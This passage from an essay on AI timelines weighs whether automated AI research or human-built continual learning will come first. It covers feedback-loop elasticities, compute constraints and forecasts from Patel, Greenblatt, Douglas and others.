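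The software progress that Forethought wants to extrapolate may also have saved mostly computing rather than data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Forethought describes software progress as getting the same capabilities from less computing and less data, but says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved. If most of the progress so far has saved computing, making progress ten times as fast will not necessarily produce a learning machine. For this reason, Forethought is unsure about training from scratch and puts more hope in better in-context learning, artificial practice data and entirely new methods.

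Forethought expects some delays. Today's models work well with the transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, answers and programs about it, but no such material will exist for a technique an AI has just invented. Training data will also be harder to improve once it has to be better than what the best experts can provide. Forethought would be surprised if these problems doubled the length of the software phase. It is less confident about reaching that phase. If RL training on one skill continues to transfer poorly to others, companies may have to build data for most parts of their own research, which could delay the start of the phase considerably.

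The final phase depends on whether employers hand over their data. A firm whose methods are its main advantage has a strong reason to refuse, since an AI company could teach those methods to the firm's competitors. Forethought thinks an AI company could pay more than the firm's expected profits, or train a private copy that works only for that firm. Private copies learn more slowly because they don't pool experience. Staff may resist, owners may prefer to run their own business, and laws may protect customers' records. Some knowledge is also held by only one person, so the AI would have to learn it by following that person at work. Forethought still guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year, because once one firm shares its data, the others can't refuse for long.

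### Whether a poor learner can invent a good one

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* disputes the first step of this route. Patel finds it very implausible that automated researchers without "the basic learning capabilities that children have" will solve a problem people have failed to solve for most of a century. He compares the idea to a shopkeeper who loses money on every sale and plans to make it up in volume.

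But an inventor doesn't need to have the ability she is trying to build. Aircraft designers can't fly, and evolution produced human learning without itself learning the way humans do. The search for a learning machine needs a way to tell better learners from worse ones, and a program can provide that. It can train each candidate, test it on games the candidate has never seen, and count the attempts needed to reach a fixed score. So finding a learning machine may be a better-defined task than most of the jobs the machine would later do.

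Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defended a view like this against Patel in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, an interview from August 2026. Companies can give a model thousands of small research problems, such as training a tiny language model to a set standard with less computing power. A researcher trying to halve the training time can see when she is halfway there, whereas in mathematics it is often hard to tell whether a failed proof was nearly right. Improvements also tend to add up. Greenblatt expects skill at these small problems to carry over fairly well to real research.

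He thinks decisions about very large experiments are the weak point, because a company gets only a few tries at them. The problem concerns the third condition for a well-defined task, that cases in use resemble those in training. A method that helps a tiny model may do nothing for one a million times larger, and grading the method at that size is expensive.

Patel raised a different doubt, that building a learning machine might take an idea as big as group theory. AI has settled some hard mathematical questions but hasn't founded anything of that size. Greenblatt replied that machine learning is a shallow subject by comparison, with big ideas that are quick to explain and most of the difficulty in the details. In Greenblatt's view, developers could probably have trained GPT-3 to reason, with interesting results, if they had got enough of those details right. Patel asked why the many researchers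 working on reasoning in 2022 hadn't managed it. Greenblatt said that experiments with fewer bugs would have helped, and that large amounts of computing make up for imperfect methods.

That answer suggests that no brilliant idea is missing, but also that a million automated researchers sharing the same computers may be much less useful than we would expect from their number.

One commenter on Patel's June essay on Dwarkesh Podcast expects AI to automate AI research before it can learn from as little data as the best humans need, because a company can compensate for slow learning with practice environments, far more data than any person sees, and the ability to teach a skill once and copy it. The commenter agrees with Patel that white-collar work will not be automated this way without further progress. Someone can therefore reject Douglas's route to transformative change and accept Forethought's.

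### What AI companies' purchases imply

Patel also objects that AI companies' spending shows they expect models to go on generalising badly. He argues that a machine that learned on the job would make most of the training tasks they buy pointless, and that an automated AI researcher would not need to learn how to make a consultant's slides.

Patel grants that common skills, such as using a browser, are worth training in advance. A stronger reply is that a company buys training data to earn money before the learning machine arrives. If a set of slide-making tasks costs $10 million and brings in an extra $2 million a month, it pays for itself in five months. Even a company certain that the set will be worthless in a year should buy it. Such purchases show only that the company doesn't expect a learning machine before the data has paid for itself.

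Longer commitments are better evidence of what companies expect. In the Greenblatt interview, Patel cites a news report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for the environment maker Mechanize. Google would not pay that much for a business it expected to be obsolete by next spring. But it would also get the staff, and automating AI research requires programming environments, so the price fits Forethought's story about as well as Patel's.

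Greenblatt and Patel also disagree about how much the experts' work matters. Greenblatt guesses that companies spend ten or twenty times as much on computing as on data, and concludes that data has not driven most of the progress. Patel answers that everything would stop without oil, though it is only 1.5% of the economy. He is right that something can be essential even if little is spent on it. But Greenblatt mainly argues that people have become much better at designing environments and at having AI build them, so removing the last couple of doublings in spending on experts would have made little difference. Patel and a student, Jerry Han, have begun an experiment that bears on part of this disagreement. They are training models with each year's data and the newest methods, and with each year's methods and the newest data.

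### How strong the feedback is

If AI speeds up AI research, the resulting better AI speeds it up further. Whether this process accelerates by itself depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, state the condition with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Let A be the efficiency of the algorithms, Ȧ the rate at which researchers improve it and C the capability of the resulting AI. With human labour and computing held fixed, progress accelerates if

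ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. In ordinary industries it is well below 1, because the easy improvements come first. The product describes the loop in which better algorithms improve AI, which then finds better algorithms. Suppose the first term is 0.4, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.5%. The sum is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and progress slows down. If AI becomes twice as useful to researchers, the 0.5 becomes 1, the sum rises to 1.2, and progress accelerates.

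Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index of model performance. They estimate that each point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. Using reports of how much faster engineers work with AI, they put the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 15% would multiply productivity by four, and gains of 9% by 2.4. On this estimate, AI does speed up AI research, but not enough to sustain an acceleration. They call the calculation rough. Engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them, and AI companies don't publish what share of technical advances comes from AI. The effect also seems to be growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

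The speed-up formula helps explain why the figure is still low. Tawil notes that leading engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic claim to have automated nearly all of their coding. If coding is half of a researcher's work, automating it at most doubles her speed. Greenblatt says that current models can do machine-learning research about as well as mediocre researchers, but that mediocre researchers don't help much.

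Computing may be the tightest limit. Inference Magazine quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini who thought the project would go about five times as fast with ten times the computing. By that rule, a company that takes half of its experimental computers to run automated researchers slows its progress to

0.5^0.7 ≈ 62%

of what it was. The automated researchers must then make each remaining experiment 1.6 times as productive just to break even. If their ideas are only as good as those of the people already there, Inference Magazine concludes, the company should run none of them. Forethought regards computing as a more serious threat than data. If half of past progress in algorithms came from trying them at ever larger scale, the feedback would be half as strong without that growth, and the acceleration might never start.

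Greenblatt expects automated research to produce four or five years' worth of progress in one year. Because computing power would barely grow in that year, he estimates that matching five years of ordinary progress would require about eight years' worth of improvements in algorithms and data.

Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI could become extremely good at optimising whatever AI researchers measure and hardly any better at other work, in which case the loop would run with little effect on the economy. This matters for Forethought's route, which depends on automated researchers improving sample efficiency. They will do so only if their employers measure it well and reward it. But the route doesn't strictly need research to keep accelerating, because researchers who work at a steady 2.4 times the normal speed still do twelve years of work in five.

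### If people build the learner first

In December 2025 Patel predicted that AI companies would release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching human-level continual learning would take another five to ten years. He expects gradual progress, as happened with in-context learning after GPT-3 first made it useful, and he expects competitors to copy each step, so that no company gains a decisive lead. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on recent research into models that update their own weights, argues that continual learning may be closer than people assume. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sounded more hopeful than Patel in August 2025, according to Transformer. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem.

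Commenters under Patel's June essay describe two approaches. One, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, imagines companies fine-tuning models every week, and eventually every day, on more and more data from real jobs. Another would put a worker's whole career into the model's input and rely on in-context learning. That commenter, who has worked on the problem for almost three years, says that a software engineer's career might fill a trillion tokens, that each new word takes more computation to produce as the input grows, and that current models gain little from examples after the first few.

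Even a bad learner could be valuable if its copies share what they learn. On the podcast, Douglas suggested one that learns a thousand times less efficiently than a person. A million copies would together learn as much from a day's work as a thousand people do, and each copy would then have everything the group had learned. It is uncertain whether this sharing would work, since new training tends to damage old skills.

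A learner as efficient as a person in both data and computing would have a far more dramatic effect. The commenter who expects AI research to be automated first has estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, and that a large training run would soon do 10^27, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes of learning. So either such a machine will quickly surpass people, or learning from few examples will turn out to need much more computing than a brain uses.

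### Where the forecasters part

The forecasts are for different milestones, so the dates alone can mislead.

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas | May 2025 | an AI that can take over a white-collar job | very likely by 2027, almost certain by 2030 |
| Patel | June 2025 | AI does a small firm's taxes from start to finish | even odds by 2028 |
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | even odds by 2032 |
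| An author of *AI 2027* | June 2025 | continual learning | even odds by the end of 2028 |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | about 2035 |
| Greenblatt | August 2026 | AI research fully automated | median around 2031 |
| Greenblatt | August 2026 | AI beats people at any job | median around 2033 |

Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, offers little argument for his ten-year estimate. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, by the blogger thezvi, reports him saying that he had fifteen years of experience with predictions and that this one felt like ten years. Thezvi thinks that is a very long time to wait for useful agents, though a less strange estimate for full AGI.

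Douglas and Patel disagree about premise 2 as it applies to office work in general. Douglas treats a job as a large set of tasks, and thinks developers can record each one and train AI to do it. Patel thinks employees are valuable because of what they learn between tasks. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel still holds that AI can't do whole jobs as well as people if it has to rely on written notes from one session to the next.

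Patel heard in his interview about *AI 2027* that continual learning was his only serious disagreement with it. Both sides think continual learning will be hard at the present pace. But *AI 2027* predicts that AI will soon write programs better than any person, that research will then speed up, and that an idea otherwise due in 2032 will arrive years early. They too disagree about premise 2, here applied only to AI research, because they differ on whether the parts of research that a program can check are enough to speed up the rest. Patel has moved somewhat on this, writing after the interview that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that such a speed-up is plausible.

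Greenblatt's median date for automated AI research and the date by which Patel gives even odds of a machine that learns on the job are only a year apart. Neither claims to be nearly that precise, so their forecasts don't settle which will come first.

Tawil cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect transformative effects to take decades whichever comes first, partly because models remain unreliable and partly because organisations are slow to rearrange their work around a new technology. Patel answers with an argument from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, that skilled immigrants start working in an unfamiliar economy at once. Employers don't redesign the firm for a new colleague, because she adapts to it. Narrow AI can't adapt in this way, so Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable is much more plausible for task-by-task automation than for a learning machine.
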